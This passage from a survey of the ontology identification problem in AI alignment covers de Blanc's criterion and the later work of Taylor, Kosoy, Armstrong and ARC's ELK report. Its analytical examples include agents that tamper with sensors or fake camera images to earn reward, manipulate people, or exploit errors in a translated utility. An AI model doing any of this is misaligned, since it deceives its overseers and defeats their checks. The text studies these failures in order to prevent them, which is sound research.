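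He also observes that refusing to believe in a universe has the same effect as not caring about it. Suppose a second agent does consider universes made of quarks, gives them a total probability p, and assigns them all the same utility c. The expected utility of an action a is then

pc + (1 − p)V(a),

where V(a) is the expected amount of diamond in the atomic universes if the agent takes that action. The first term is the same for every action, so the agent picks the action with the highest V(a). An agent that gives quark universes a probability of zero does exactly the same. AIXI-atomic never adopts the new physics and Soares's system does, but they fail in the same way.

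An agent with common sense would decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and keep making diamonds. Yudkowsky calls this utility rebinding and, without mentioning de Blanc, writes that "we don't yet have any candidate formulas for utility rebinding, period". That sentence is still in LessWrong's copy of the page, *ontology identification*.

Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim that there is no candidate formula is wrong. De Blanc's criterion takes an old utility function and two models and yields a utility function on the new model, so it is a candidate, and he wrote it at Yudkowsky's own institute. The amount of computation it needs can't disqualify it, because Yudkowsky has granted the agent unlimited computing power. The restriction to finite models is less of an obstacle than it looks, since a simulation with a fixed amount of memory has finitely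 many states. In his preceding sentence, Yudkowsky claims only that nobody has a crisp formula that seems likely to give commonsense results, which is easier to defend.

De Blanc's criterion comes close to solving one of Yudkowsky's own examples. Yudkowsky asks whether a diamond maximiser that learns about neutrons should count carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon-12. Suppose the old model has carbon and nitrogen atoms that never change, and a chemical test that always tells them apart. The new model splits carbon into C-12 and C-14, and each year a C-14 atom turns into nitrogen with a small probability d. If waiting is the only command, the best φ maps C-14 to "carbon" with a probability of about 1 − 0.4d. The half-life of C-14 is about 5,700 years, so d is about 0.00012. If carbon has a utility of 1 and nitrogen 0, a C-14 atom has a utility of about 0.99995, which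 most people would accept.

The method can fail if the example also includes a scale. In the old model every carbon atom weighs 12 units, but in the new one a C-14 atom gives the reading "carbon, 14". No old state can produce that reading, so every pair of maps scores infinity. The method therefore fails on the measurement that reveals isotopes, unless the designers allowed for faulty readings in the old model. Evidence that forces an agent to give up a model will often be a signal that no state in that model can produce.

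Yudkowsky doubts that a formula alone could settle such cases, because he thinks they involve values. He compares C-14 with a chimpanzee. People used to valuing whole human minds learn that minds have parts, many of which chimpanzees share. Any new definition of "person" in terms of those parts then determines how much a chimpanzee matters. De Blanc's criterion would settle this by predictive fit. Yudkowsky would rather have the agent notice ambiguous cases and ask its programmers, though he sees that the agent might then need to find "programmers" in a universe of quantum fields.

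For further research, Yudkowsky suggests that designers could restrict the agent to hypotheses in a language people can read, such as networks of causes. They could then search the winning hypothesis for a structure that fits a description of carbon, much as Hibbard had proposed in 2011, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, as Soares suggested. Neither search uses a map between models. Yudkowsky also expects the problem to appear long before an agent discovers new physics. If the agent merely finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds, a hard-coded tool for finding them may stop working.

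A commenter on the page objected that the whole difficulty might be an artefact of the example. The commenter argued that because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write the definition directly into the agent's ontology, which everyone agrees is hopeless for real human values. An agent that first learned what a "programmer" is from its perceptions could repeat the process under a new physical theory. The commenter accepted that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem, but thought this a strange way to attack it. The objection also applies to de Blanc's method, which begins with programmers assigning utilities to states by hand. However, the commenter's alternative moves the difficulty to the learning process, which must pick out the right cause of the agent's perceptions each time.

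### Taylor's map from the AI's model to a person's

Jessica Taylor, another MIRI researcher, made the clearest use of de Blanc's construction in a forum post in late 2015. She sketched an AI that would learn a person's values from behaviour and act on them with full autonomy. She didn't recommend building such an AI and thought her models were almost certainly wrong, but she wanted something concrete to criticise.

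The AI has a world model, Ω_AI, and the person has a different one, Ω_H. Both have the same parts as de Blanc's finite state models, plus probabilities for the starting state. The person's utility function, U_H, assigns a value to each complete history of states in Ω_H. Taylor sees three ways for the AI to plan once it has inferred Ω_H and U_H.

- It can imitate the person.
- It can search for plans that turn out well according to the person's own model. This uses the AI's greater ability to search but not its better predictions.
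- It can translate the person's utility function into its own model and plan there, using everything it knows.

For the third option she writes

U_AI(ω) = E[U_H(φ(ω))],

where ω is a history in the AI's model and φ(ω) is a randomly chosen history in the person's model that represents it. This is de Blanc's translated utility with histories in place of states, and she refers to his paper for a way to find the map. The direction is the same too, from the model that the AI believes to the model in which someone stated the goal.

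In de Blanc's plan, however, programmers write the old model themselves, while Taylor's AI has to guess it from a person's behaviour. Someone who steers a vacuum cleaner past a dirty square may not have noticed the dirt, may not mind it, or may have made a mistake, and each explanation implies a different combination of model, utility function and habits. Taylor notes that many such combinations will fit the same behaviour. The AI would therefore be unsure of both the goal it is translating and the model it is translating from.

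Her format does improve on de Blanc's in two ways. First, the starting probabilities can break some ties. In the earlier example of two look-alike states, where the agent is 90% sure of being in state 1, a criterion that also compared starting probabilities would prefer the identity to the swap. Second, her models are short programs. Her example, a vacuum cleaner on a row of ten squares that may each be clean or dirty, has 10,240 states. A full transition matrix for one action would have about 105 million entries, but the program needs only a few lines of code. However, φ would then have to be a program as well, and de Blanc's hill climbing offers no way to search for one.

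Taylor thought that mapping states would probably be more intuitive than mapping histories, and that the choice shouldn't matter much. The choice doesn't matter when the value of a history is a sum over its steps, because only the average translation of each state then counts, but it can matter for other goals. Suppose φ translates a state as "healthy plant" or "sick plant" with equal probability, the AI's world stays in that state for ten steps, and the person wants the plant healthy throughout. Drawing a translation separately at each step gives the history a utility of (½)¹⁰, or about 0.001, while drawing one translation for the whole history gives ½.

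At the end of the post she adds that treating ontology identification as a mapping between states, as de Blanc does, has some theoretical problems. She doesn't say what they are, but hopes to discuss them in a future post.

### Two demands on the map

Taylor argues that the third way of planning needs a mapping method far more powerful and reliable than the diamond example suggests. The map has to handle abstract concepts. Suppose the person's model includes their own autonomy. If the AI manipulates the person, φ must translate that history into one where autonomy is low, even though the AI's model may describe only particles or software. Taylor warns that such concepts depend on values and may not help anyone predict anything.

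De Blanc's criterion is poorly suited to this because it keeps a distinction only if doing so improves predictions. When a sensor barely distinguished healthy plants from sick ones, the criterion led to tracking a coin in a sealed box instead. Successful manipulation could be even harder to detect from signals, because a manipulated person may speak and act much like a contented one.

Her second requirement is that φ be right for nearly every history in the AI's model. The AI searches for the history with the highest translated utility, so in effect it also searches for mistakes in φ. Suppose the best history that φ translates correctly has a utility of 0.9, and φ wrongly gives a utility of 1 to one terrible history out of a billion. A random choice would almost never hit the error, but an AI that can bring that history about will choose it. Low average error therefore doesn't prevent this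 failure, and de Blanc's sum of divergences essentially measures an average over states.

Taylor considers two ways people might catch such errors by inspecting the AI's plan before it acts. If they predict the plan's results with the person's own model, they may miss whatever that model leaves out. For example, a plan that depends on nanotechnology would appear to do nothing. If the AI predicts the results and uses φ to translate them for people, the forecast will be better, but any error in φ will corrupt the explanation as well as the utility. This second check works best when φ is right and the AI has misjudged U_H, but Taylor thinks errors in φ are more likely.

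### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was sceptical of MIRI's approach, questioned whether ontology identification was worth isolating. He was more concerned with what he called the easy goal inference problem, working out what a person wants even with unlimited data about what that person would do in any situation. He couldn't see how to solve that without also handling differences of ontology, or how a solution to ontology identification would help with it. MIRI seemed to him to reason that ontology identification was a reasonable place to start because any full solution must address it. He concluded from the same premise that finding a special-case solution first didn't matter.

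Taylor mostly agreed that a good enough account of human error would also cover errors that come from a different ontology. She gave two reasons to keep working on ontology identification. Easy versions of the problem would be useful outside value learning, for instance in a system that carries out concrete physical tasks, and she knew of few promising ways to work on goal inference directly. Christiano accepted the second point but thought it counted against the whole approach. The ways he knew to avoid goal inference defined everything in terms of human behaviour, and they would also avoid ontology identification.

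They also disagreed about models with several levels. Christiano doubted that human knowledge consists of facts about the world at various degrees of coarseness, and expected anyone who tried to model it that way to need ever more kinds of representation. Taylor conceded that coarse descriptions would not be enough, but she thought a few researchers could plausibly produce, within a few years, a useful model that keeps the concept of diamond while it learns new physics.

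The exchange partly changed Taylor's mind, and she wrote that she was now more inclined to look for approaches that avoid ontology identification, such as a version of her second way of planning in which the AI contributes its predictions but not its internal representation. Christiano has the stronger case on value learning, because a solution for diamonds would settle little when judged by Taylor's own two demands. His argument is weaker against studying the special case to find out what is possible. De Blanc's finite models are a very special case, yet they show that no rule based on structure alone can choose between look-alike states, and this limit applies to more ambitious methods as well.

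### Constantin and Pärnpuu

Outside MIRI, the mathematician Sarah Constantin discussed de Blanc's paper in 2015, in a series of blog posts on concepts and values. She took its main message to be that small changes in an ontology should yield "near-isomorphisms" between utility functions. De Blanc asked for a near-isomorphism between the states of the two models, and the utilities follow from that. The difference matters because, when two models are almost the same but have states that look alike, a map with a perfect score can still reverse the utilities.

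Constantin's proposal treats a change of ontology like any other action. The agent uses its present model to predict what it would do after the change, and makes the change only if the predicted results are good by its present values. De Blanc's method, by contrast, chooses φ without considering the utilities. Constantin's rule would protect an agent from changes it can foresee going wrong, but the agent makes that prediction with the model it has reason to replace.

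Rao Pärnpuu's 2016 master's thesis in philosophy at the University of Tartu in Estonia, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, is the longest treatment from these years. Pärnpuu names de Blanc as the first person to define the problem and argues that it is several problems of unequal difficulty. Four of these problems are below.

| Kind of change | Example | What Pärnpuu thinks the agent needs |
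|---|---|---|
| Simple reduction | Heat turns out to be molecular motion | A "bridge law" that links old terms to new ones |
| Multiple realisability | Different brain states all amount to pain | More observation, and sometimes theory |
| Incommensurability | Einstein's physics replaces Newton's | An understanding of both theories |
| New environmental context | A driving agent learns how vast the universe is | A test of whether the change serves the original intent |

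(A fifth kind covers changes of social context, such as a gesture that is polite in one country and rude in another.)

De Blanc's φ is in effect a probabilistic bridge law, so it belongs in the first row. It also handles the second row more easily than Pärnpuu's ranking suggests, because φ runs from new states to old ones and any number of brain states can map to the single old state "pain". The method is weakest on the third row, since it assumes that the two models have roughly similar structures.

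Pärnpuu also adapts the corridor, placing the agent in a grid of four rows with four squares each. The agent can move only left and right, and wants to reach the right end. The top row then gains a fifth square while the agent is in the second row, so the agent cannot reach the rightmost square of the grid. Pärnpuu says it is not obvious what would happen. But if the models list only the squares that the agent can reach, de Blanc's criterion implies that it should go to the right end of its own row. Those four squares behave as before, so the two models are isomorphic.

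When the context changes, Pärnpuu suggests that the agent simulate its success under both the old model and the new one, and keep whichever gives the better result. This is risky because an agent that chooses models by how much success they predict has a reason to prefer ones that overstate it. In the room with the indicator light, it could keep a model in which the room is always warm.

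## Rewards defined by observable consequences, from 2019

De Blanc, Soares and Taylor each took a goal stated in one model and looked for it in another. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) cites de Blanc's problem and avoids that search by allowing only rewards that are "automatically defined in all ontologies". Such a reward depends on what the agent would observe if it acted in various ways. Every model that uses the agent's commands and signals predicts those observations, so the reward has a value in every such model.

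Kosoy's subject is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act well from experience. In the standard theory, the agent sees its reward at every step, but people often pursue goals whose results they never see. Her example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and gives money to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa.

### A goal that nobody could learn to pursue

Attaching rewards to hidden states, as de Blanc does, is the obvious way to describe such goals, but Kosoy shows with a three-state example that it can make learning impossible. The agent starts in a state worth ½ and then moves between a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0. In one possible world, the first of its two actions always leads to the good state and the second to the bad one, and in the other possible world the actions are swapped. The best plan for one world is therefore the worst for the other, and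 the agent will never find out which world it is in because it always receives the same signal.

Suppose each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before. An agent that knew which world it was in would collect 9.5 in total, while an agent that thought both worlds equally likely could expect only 5, whatever it did. Replacing the hidden reward with the agent's own estimate of it, which is always ½ here, would hide this loss, which a theory of learning needs to measure. The uncertain agent would still expect 5, but a fully informed agent would also seem to earn 5.

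Kosoy blames the practice of rewarding states that are "just abstract labels in a model". The good and bad states have different rewards but no observable differences. She compares this to Alice caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster in a world that behaves the same whether or not the monster exists. Caring about people in Africa is different, because someone can check how they are.

### States made of predictions

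Kosoy therefore replaces labelled states with instrumental states, which she builds up one step at a time.

- Looking zero steps ahead, there is nothing to predict, so there is only one instrumental state.
- Looking one step ahead, an instrumental state gives the probability of each observation after each action.
- Looking one step further, it also gives, for each action and each observation that might follow, the shorter instrumental state in which the agent would then find itself.

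A full instrumental state continues this forever. Two states in different models are the same instrumental state if they give the same predictions for every way of acting, whatever their labels.

An instrumental reward function assigns a number to every instrumental state. It must be continuous, so predictions about the distant future must matter less and less. A reward of 1 if the light never turns red and 0 otherwise is not continuous, because a red reading after any number of blue ones would change the reward from 1 to 0. The function must also be affine, so a mixture of states earns the corresponding average of their rewards. For example, suppose a machine is about to toss a fair coin and display the result forever. No observation distinguishes it from an even lottery between a machine certain to display heads and one certain to display tails, so its reward must be halfway between theirs.

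The room with the indicator light shows how this works without a map. De Blanc's states show a signal before the agent acts, so the predictions here start with the present signal. Designers who want a warm room could reward the chance that the light is red now, or that it will be red after the agent waits one step. Both rewards can be rescaled to give 0 for "cold" and 1 for "warm" in the old model, which gives them these values in the new one.

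| Reward | Cold air, cold walls | Warm air, cold walls | Warm air, warm walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red now | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red after waiting | 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| De Blanc's translation | 0 | 0.91 | 1 |

The first reward is for wanting warm air, and the second is for wanting a room that stays warm. De Blanc's criterion could not distinguish between these two goals. The second reward also assigns a higher value to a room with warm walls than to the old model's best state.

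### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

Instrumental rewards can also be described as exactly those rewards that an experiment can estimate without bias. An experiment here is a rule for acting, together with a score that depends on what the agent did and saw. The rule may involve chance, but it has to stop with probability 1 in every possible environment. Kosoy's first theorem is that the average score of any experiment with bounded scores is a continuous affine function of the instrumental state in which the experiment began. Conversely, every continuous affine reward between 0 and 1 is the average score of some experiment with scores between −2 and 2.

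The converse is less obvious, because an agent can't try two actions from the same starting point. Suppose the reward is the average of the chance of a red light after heating and the chance of a red light after waiting. In a cold room these chances are 0.69 and 0.27, so the reward is 0.48. The agent can toss a coin to decide whether to heat or wait, then score 1 for red and 0 for blue. Over many runs, its score averages 0.48. If a reward depends on the whole future, the agent can choose at random how far ahead to look.

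An agent's experiments may spoil what it is trying to measure. Kosoy imagines a paperclip-making agent outside a closed box, using levers to bend scrap metal inside. Opening a shutter lets the agent see the metal but also makes the machinery move chaotically, which ruins any paperclips. The agent should open the shutter occasionally to learn which lever movements work, then keep it closed and make paperclips that it will never see.

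This separates instrumental rewards from goals on percepts. For example, an agent that wanted to see red preferred putting a filter over the light to heating the room. Suppose the agent can also remove the filter, and its reward is instead the probability that the light would look red without the filter. Using the filter leaves a 0.30 chance that the room is warm, which gives a reward of 0.41. Heating the room gives 0.746, so the agent heats it.

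Kosoy also proves a bound on regret, the gap between the reward a learning agent gets and what it would have got had it known its environment from the start. The bound covers agents that see their state in full but don't know what it is worth, such as a robot that must sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. It requires finitely many states, no irreversible mistakes, and an agent that can estimate its reward in a bounded average time. As the agent becomes more patient, its average loss per step shrinks to zero, roughly as the cube root of 1/h, where h is the number of steps over which rewards matter to it. Cutting the loss tenfold therefore takes a horizon about a thousand times longer, compared with a hundred times when rewards are visible and the rate is a square root. De Blanc's models have hidden states, which Kosoy left to later work.

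### Two tests for one corridor cell

An instrumental reward needs no translation, but designers still have to choose it. Suppose they know only the four-cell corridor and want the agent in cell 2. They could test whether the agent is not at the left end now but would be after one step left. Or they could test whether it would be at the right end after two steps right but not after one. In the four-cell corridor, both tests pick out only cell 2. In the five-cell corridor, the first still picks out cell 2, but the second picks out cell 3.

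| Goal | Four cells | Five cells |
|---|---|---|
| Test from the left | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Test from the right | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) |
| De Blanc's φ | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0.50, 0, 0) |

Each test is a complete instrumental reward, and both exactly match what the designers wrote about the old corridor. The designers could also run the left test with probability p and the right test otherwise, which would give new cell 2 a reward of p and new cell 3 a reward of 1 − p.

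Designers have even more freedom than this, because they can give the nine cells of the two corridors any rewards they like. Suppose the agent moves right four times and then left four times, recording its readings. When it first reaches the right end depends on where it started, and the trip back to the left end takes three steps in the old corridor and four in the new one. The readings therefore identify its starting cell among all nine, and designers can set each cell's reward by scoring each possible record of readings. The four old utilities place no limit on the five new ones, so requiring a goal to make sense in every model does not determine how to extend it.

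Designers who can state their test directly may not mind, since the format lets them specify whether they meant one step from the left wall or two steps from the right. De Blanc's designers could not specify this. But designers who wrote a test believing there were four cells might not have noticed that they had a choice.

### Starting from a single ontology

At the end of the post, Kosoy returns to de Blanc's starting point, a reward stated in only one ontology, and asks how to extend it to all instrumental states. She doesn't know whether his translation yields an instrumental reward and sees no reason it should. The earlier case of the plant and the coin in a sealed box shows that it might not. The better-scoring map made the agent want heads, but heads and tails are the same instrumental state in that case, so no instrumental reward can prefer one to the other.

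One approach is geometric. The old states and their mixtures occupy a small flat region of the space of instrumental states, and the task is to extend an affine function from that region to the whole space. One could choose the extension with the smallest slope, or project every instrumental state onto the region by some preferred rule. Kosoy warns that several extensions usually tie for the smallest slope under the natural ways of measuring it, so this may not achieve much.

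Her other suggestion is Occam's razor. The agent would choose the extension whose experiment and scores have the shortest program, or average over extensions and give shorter programs more weight. In the corridor, the left test needs fewer steps, so it might have the shorter program. If it were one bit shorter and the two tests were the only candidates, averaging would give new cell 2 a reward of ⅔ and new cell 3 a reward of ⅓. Colthurst had also wanted to use simplicity to help choose among utility functions. Kosoy specifies more exactly what the program must compute, but the result still depends on the programming language, and a different language could reverse the order of candidates that differ by only a few bits. She left all of this to future research.

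### Goals that no observation can reach

Defining rewards by observable consequences avoids translation but rules out some goals. An agent can't want the coin in the sealed box to show heads if nothing it could do would ever reveal the coin. Nor can it prefer a safe machine to a leaking one if the two behave identically forever. De Blanc's utility functions can express both preferences, although his criterion may then swap or blend states that look alike.

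The agent's actions can also affect whether a goal is allowed. Once a permanent filter is in place, a warm room and a cold one are the same instrumental state and must earn the same reward. If the designers' test still counts a red reading as a success, the agent has an incentive to install such a filter. The designers could guard against this by also cooling the room and checking that the light turns blue.

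The agent's own death is the hardest case. Suppose a bodyguard robot can save someone only by stepping in front of the bullets, which will destroy it. Kosoy's agents receive signals forever, so she represents death by a special signal that, once received, never stops. All deaths are therefore the same instrumental state, with the same fixed reward, so the robot's reward after its death can't depend on whether the person survived, which is the only thing that would make the sacrifice worthwhile.

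She considered three possible solutions. The agent might expect to keep observing the world after its shutdown as a "ghost" whose actions have no effect, but she called this fragile. Designers could give different rewards to dead states that look the same, but that would remove all guarantees about learning. Or a human adviser who knows when self-sacrifice is right could guide the agent. She thought a guarantee was plausible in that case but had not proved one.

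### Attaching value to computations

Instrumental states are also specific to one set of commands and signals, so they don't solve de Blanc's problem of an agent whose sensors change, and they don't give two agents with different sensors a common goal. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) look for a common language that doesn't mention sensors. Their agent regards itself as part of the physical universe. Each of its hypotheses may describe physical states in different terms, so defining a goal over those states would lead to an ontological crisis.

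They first consider giving every hypothesis a map from its physical states to the ontology of the goal, which is the direction of de Blanc's φ. They reject this because the agent prefers simple hypotheses, and once a hypothesis contains the map, adding a law that is simple in the goal's terms makes it only slightly more complex. For example, a law that doubles a constant of nature whenever all paperclips are red would be very complicated to state in terms of particles. If the hypothesis already defines paperclips, the law adds little complexity, and the agent would have to take it seriously. This objection does not apply to de Blanc's method, because his criterion computes φ from finished models and no model contains it.

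Kosoy and Appel attach value to computations. Roughly, a universe runs a computation if something in its physical state depends on the result. To define a goal about diamonds, designers choose a theory of physics in which they can define diamond, and write a program that simulates that physics. A history full of diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the program for that history. The agent's hypothesis about the universe may describe atoms, fields or something else, as long as it implies that the universe runs the computation. The goal can also cover things the agent never observes, including what happens after the agent is gone.

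Asked how this solves ontology identification, Kosoy replied that it asserts that facts about computations are the correct ontology, and that there are then "tricks" for translating other ontologies into it. Designers therefore still have to translate, but once for each goal rather than for each new model. They again face the choice from the corridor example. They can define diamond by its chemical properties or by its molecular structure, and the two definitions may agree in our universe but differ in another. Kosoy and Appel regard this as a matter of definition, with no single right answer. They also didn't know how to handle a theory of physics that involves chance, as even the model of the room does.

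Their 2021 version required the agent to rate a universe higher the more computations it ran, so the destruction of everything was always the worst outcome. No agent of this type could prefer an empty universe to one that contained only suffering, so a human goal of preventing suffering would be lost when translated into this format.

### The research agenda and its state in 2025

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) lists value ontology as one of five key problems and again refers readers to de Blanc. She acknowledges that there is no simple, natural way to specify instrumental rewards, and proposes "hidden rewards" as a complement. Designers would state the goal in an ontology that leaves many probabilities open. Each hypothesis about the world would supply those probabilities and include a map from its own states to the ontology's. This makes goals easy to write, but it brings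 back unlearnable cases like the one with a good and a bad state. It also attaches a map to each hypothesis, which she and Appel had argued against two years earlier.

An ontology can also rule out experiences that the agent may go on to have. Kosoy asks why the real world should agree with an ontology that merely reflects what an agent values. For example, no hypothesis that fits the four-cell corridor allows a walk of four steps from one wall to the other, so an agent restricted to such hypotheses could never believe in a fifth cell. Kosoy looks for "undogmatic" ontologies, which allow every possible sequence of observations. The instrumental states form one, and she later added a way to construct others, some of them finite. But designers who used an undogmatic ontology for the corridor would have to specify in advance what "cell 2" means in corridors of other lengths.

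In April 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren 2025) removed the restriction on physicalist goals by presenting new definitions, for which Kosoy had worked out the mathematics. The old procedure for deciding which computations a universe runs never ruled out that it runs all of them. The new one starts from the possibilities in which as few as possible run, so a hypothesis can rule out a computation and a goal can assign positive value to its absence. The drawback is that narrowing down a belief about physics can now add possibilities about which computations run.

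All physicalist agents define their goals over the same set of facts, whatever their sensors, so it is easy to say what it means for a person and an AI to want the same thing. Ogren considers the missing link to learning theory the biggest remaining gap. The 2019 rewards came with a proof that an agent can learn to pursue them, at least when it can fully observe its state. Researchers still had to define a suitable notion of regret for physicalist agents before they could prove anything similar.

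## Partial translations and shared concepts, 2020 to 2026

Kosoy's instrumental rewards were meant to make sense in every world model. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, who had ranked the possible outcomes of an ontological crisis in 2011, argued instead that people state their goals in imperfect models, and that every such goal will stop making sense somewhere. He calls it model splintering when a change of model breaks the features a goal was built on. In his view, an agent should then carry the goal over where the old features still hold, and notice where they don't.

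### Relations in place of a map

Armstrong's first formal version, *Technical model refinement formalism*, dates from August 2020. Each model has a set of features, such as temperature and pressure, a set of environments, and probabilities for those environments. The environments are the combinations of feature values that the model covers. A model has no separate component for commands and signals, though features can describe them.

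In *Generalised models as a category*, from early 2021, a relation r takes the place of de Blanc's φ. A relation is just a list of links between old environments and new ones, and an environment may have several links or none. To count as a proper translation, r must satisfy

Q₀(A) ≤ Q₁(r(A)) and Q₁(B) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(B)).

Here Q₀ and Q₁ are the probabilities in the old and new models. A is any set of old environments, and r(A) contains every new environment linked to something in A. Similarly, B is any set of new environments, and r⁻¹(B) contains every old environment linked to something in B. Armstrong pictures probability flowing along the links from old environments to new ones, so r(A) must have at least as much probability as A.

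Suppose the old model of the room gives "cold" a probability of 0.4 and "warm" 0.6, and the new model gives its three states 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A relation that links "cold" to states 1 and 2, and "warm" to states 2 and 3, passes. Without the link between "cold" and state 2 it would fail, because all 0.4 from "cold" would have to go to state 1, which has a probability of only 0.3.

The flows in this example also determine a φ. State 1 receives 0.3 from "cold", so the remaining 0.1 must go to state 2, which receives its other 0.2 from "warm". State 2 is then two-thirds warm, and its translated utility would be 0.67. This figure depends on how often each state occurs, whereas de Blanc's criterion weights all states equally.

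However, the test is easy to pass. A relation that links every old state to every new one always satisfies both inequalities if the probabilities in each model add up to 1. A relation that swaps two look-alike states with equal probabilities can also pass. Armstrong's conditions can therefore rule out some proposed translations, but they don't identify the right one. He also proves that a one-to-one relation preserves every probability, and that proper relations can be chained together, so his models form a category in the mathematical sense. A follow-up post, *Generalised models*, compares the probabilities of two models when the relation between them is imperfect. De Blanc uses KL divergence for that comparison.

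In slides for a talk at the Topos Institute, a mathematics research centre, Armstrong acknowledged that the category theory makes little use of the features or of improvements in a model's probabilities, and that changes of model remain hard to understand.

### Rewards with gaps

The 2020 version handles rewards with a map q from new environments to old ones, the same direction as φ, but q may cover only some of the new environments. Where q applies, a new environment must have the same reward as its old counterpart. Elsewhere, the reward must come from a "natural" extension. The reward has splintered if there is no such extension or more than one.

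De Blanc's example goal, standing at the right end of the corridor, becomes ambiguous when the corridor gains a fifth cell. Matching cells by their distance from the left wall puts the goal in the fourth cell, while matching them by their distance from the right wall puts it in the fifth.

| Matching by distance from | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no counterpart |
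| Right wall | no counterpart | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

De Blanc's criterion selects the right end, while under Armstrong's definition the old goal doesn't determine which of the two to choose. Armstrong's result is more faithful to what the designers wrote down. The agent could then ask them which they meant, or act cautiously until it knew.

The weak point is the word "natural", which Armstrong explains only as some form of simplicity. An extension that assigned cell 5 a utility of 1,000 would agree with the first row wherever that row has a value. Excluding it requires a definition of what makes an extension simple, and Colthurst and Kosoy reached the same difficulty. Armstrong knew the 2011 paper, but neither of his posts mentions de Blanc, so his formalism is best treated as a parallel.

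### Concept extrapolation

By 2022 Armstrong had moved to a company, Aligned AI, to work on what he calls concept extrapolation, or extending a concept sensibly after it has splintered. He describes experiments with image classifiers in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview with the researcher Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP.

In a benchmark task published by Aligned AI, every training image of a smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, and every other face has "sad". A classifier can classify all of these images correctly by reading the word or by looking at the face. When it is later given smiling faces with "sad" written on them, it should produce both interpretations instead of keeping only one.

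A simpler test uses pairs of handwritten digits, and every labelled image shows either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could also use any curve or half-digit as a feature. Unlabelled images of a zero above a one show that the top and bottom digits can vary separately, so the program needs one candidate for each. If the new images mixed the left and right halves of digits instead, it would need different candidates. The program can therefore learn from the unlabelled images which ambiguities it has to resolve, but not how to resolve them.

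Armstrong says that fairly standard training methods can do this. He gives no scores in the interview, so it is evidence of how the method works but not of how well it works. He thought the same approach could be used for CoinRun, a video game in which agents that always found the coin at the far right learned to run right and ignore it.

Filan objected that the world is always new in some way. For instance, the Bitcoin blockchain gets longer nearly every day. When it does, someone's wish for a high bank balance could stay the same or reverse into a wish for a low balance, and past evidence is consistent with both. Armstrong replied that the agent should ignore such a reversal when nothing in the person's behaviour suggests it. He also suggested combining the remaining candidates with diminishing returns, such as by adding their logarithms. In the corridor, an agent that alternated between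 cells 4 and 5 would satisfy each candidate half the time, which would score higher than satisfying one fully and the other not at all.

Armstrong called this combination a placeholder and accepted that it fails when two candidates are exactly opposed. He also acknowledged that the reply relies on people's judgement of which changes are relevant. He didn't know whether the category of generalised models was useful except as a thinking tool. He had built it so that any change of ontology could be written in one format, and he expected experiments to show which methods of extrapolation work.

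### Asking a model what it knows

Armstrong's approach takes a partial translation as given. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) call this approach "the other half" of ontology identification and look for the first half, a translation that works in straightforward cases. Paul Christiano had doubted in 2015 that ontology identification was worth isolating as a problem, but he now made it central to the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit he had founded.

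The report's example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences look good because they put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the diamond is gone. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the AI to report that the diamond is gone.

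ELK has a reporter in place of φ. The reporter is a program that reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions in human terms. The report assumes for simplicity that the AI and the person both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. A good reporter would compute each of the person's variables from the AI's. For example, if the AI records what is at every point in space, the reporter can find the diamond's coordinates and check whether they are inside the vault. Like Taylor's map, the reporter goes from the AI's model to the person's. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the two models.

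People can train a reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that would do equally well in training. The "direct translator" works as intended. The "human simulator" uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
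|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect fake image | No | Yes |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data with reliable labels. Both reporters answer them perfectly, so the data doesn't favor the translator. If the people labeling the data make mistakes, the simulator has an advantage because it reproduces them.

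### ARC's counterexample to de Blanc

Christiano and colleagues call de Blanc's paper the first writeup of ontology identification that they know of, and say they use the term in roughly the same way as earlier researchers. Unlike most later writers, they also discuss his method, rejecting it in a footnote. Suppose the real world is in state X, but tampering makes it look to the person like state Y. Translating X as Y best satisfies de Blanc's objective, since this exactly reproduces how the person expects the world to behave.

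A small version of the vault example confirms this. The person's model has two states, "safe" and "gone", and the camera shows a diamond with probability 0.99 in "safe" and 0.01 in "gone". The AI's model adds a third state in which the diamond is gone but the camera shows it with probability 0.99. The only command is "wait", and the state never changes. With the best ψ for each φ, the corrected criterion gives these scores.

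| φ translates the third state as | Score in nats | Translated utility, if "safe" is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Gone" | 6.37 | 0 |
| "Safe" | 1.39 | 1 |

The wrong translation scores much better because the criterion can use only the camera as evidence. De Blanc rejected reward signals because an agent might manipulate them, but under his own method this agent would get the highest score for fooling the camera.

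The result is different if the person understands the trick. Suppose both models have a state for a successful fake, and a command that removes the diamond and installs the fake image. That command turns "safe" into "fake" but never the reverse, so the two states are no longer interchangeable, and only the correct matching gives a score of zero. De Blanc's criterion can therefore identify tampering that the person's model describes, but ELK is about tampering that is missing from that model.

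### Attempts to favour the honest reporter

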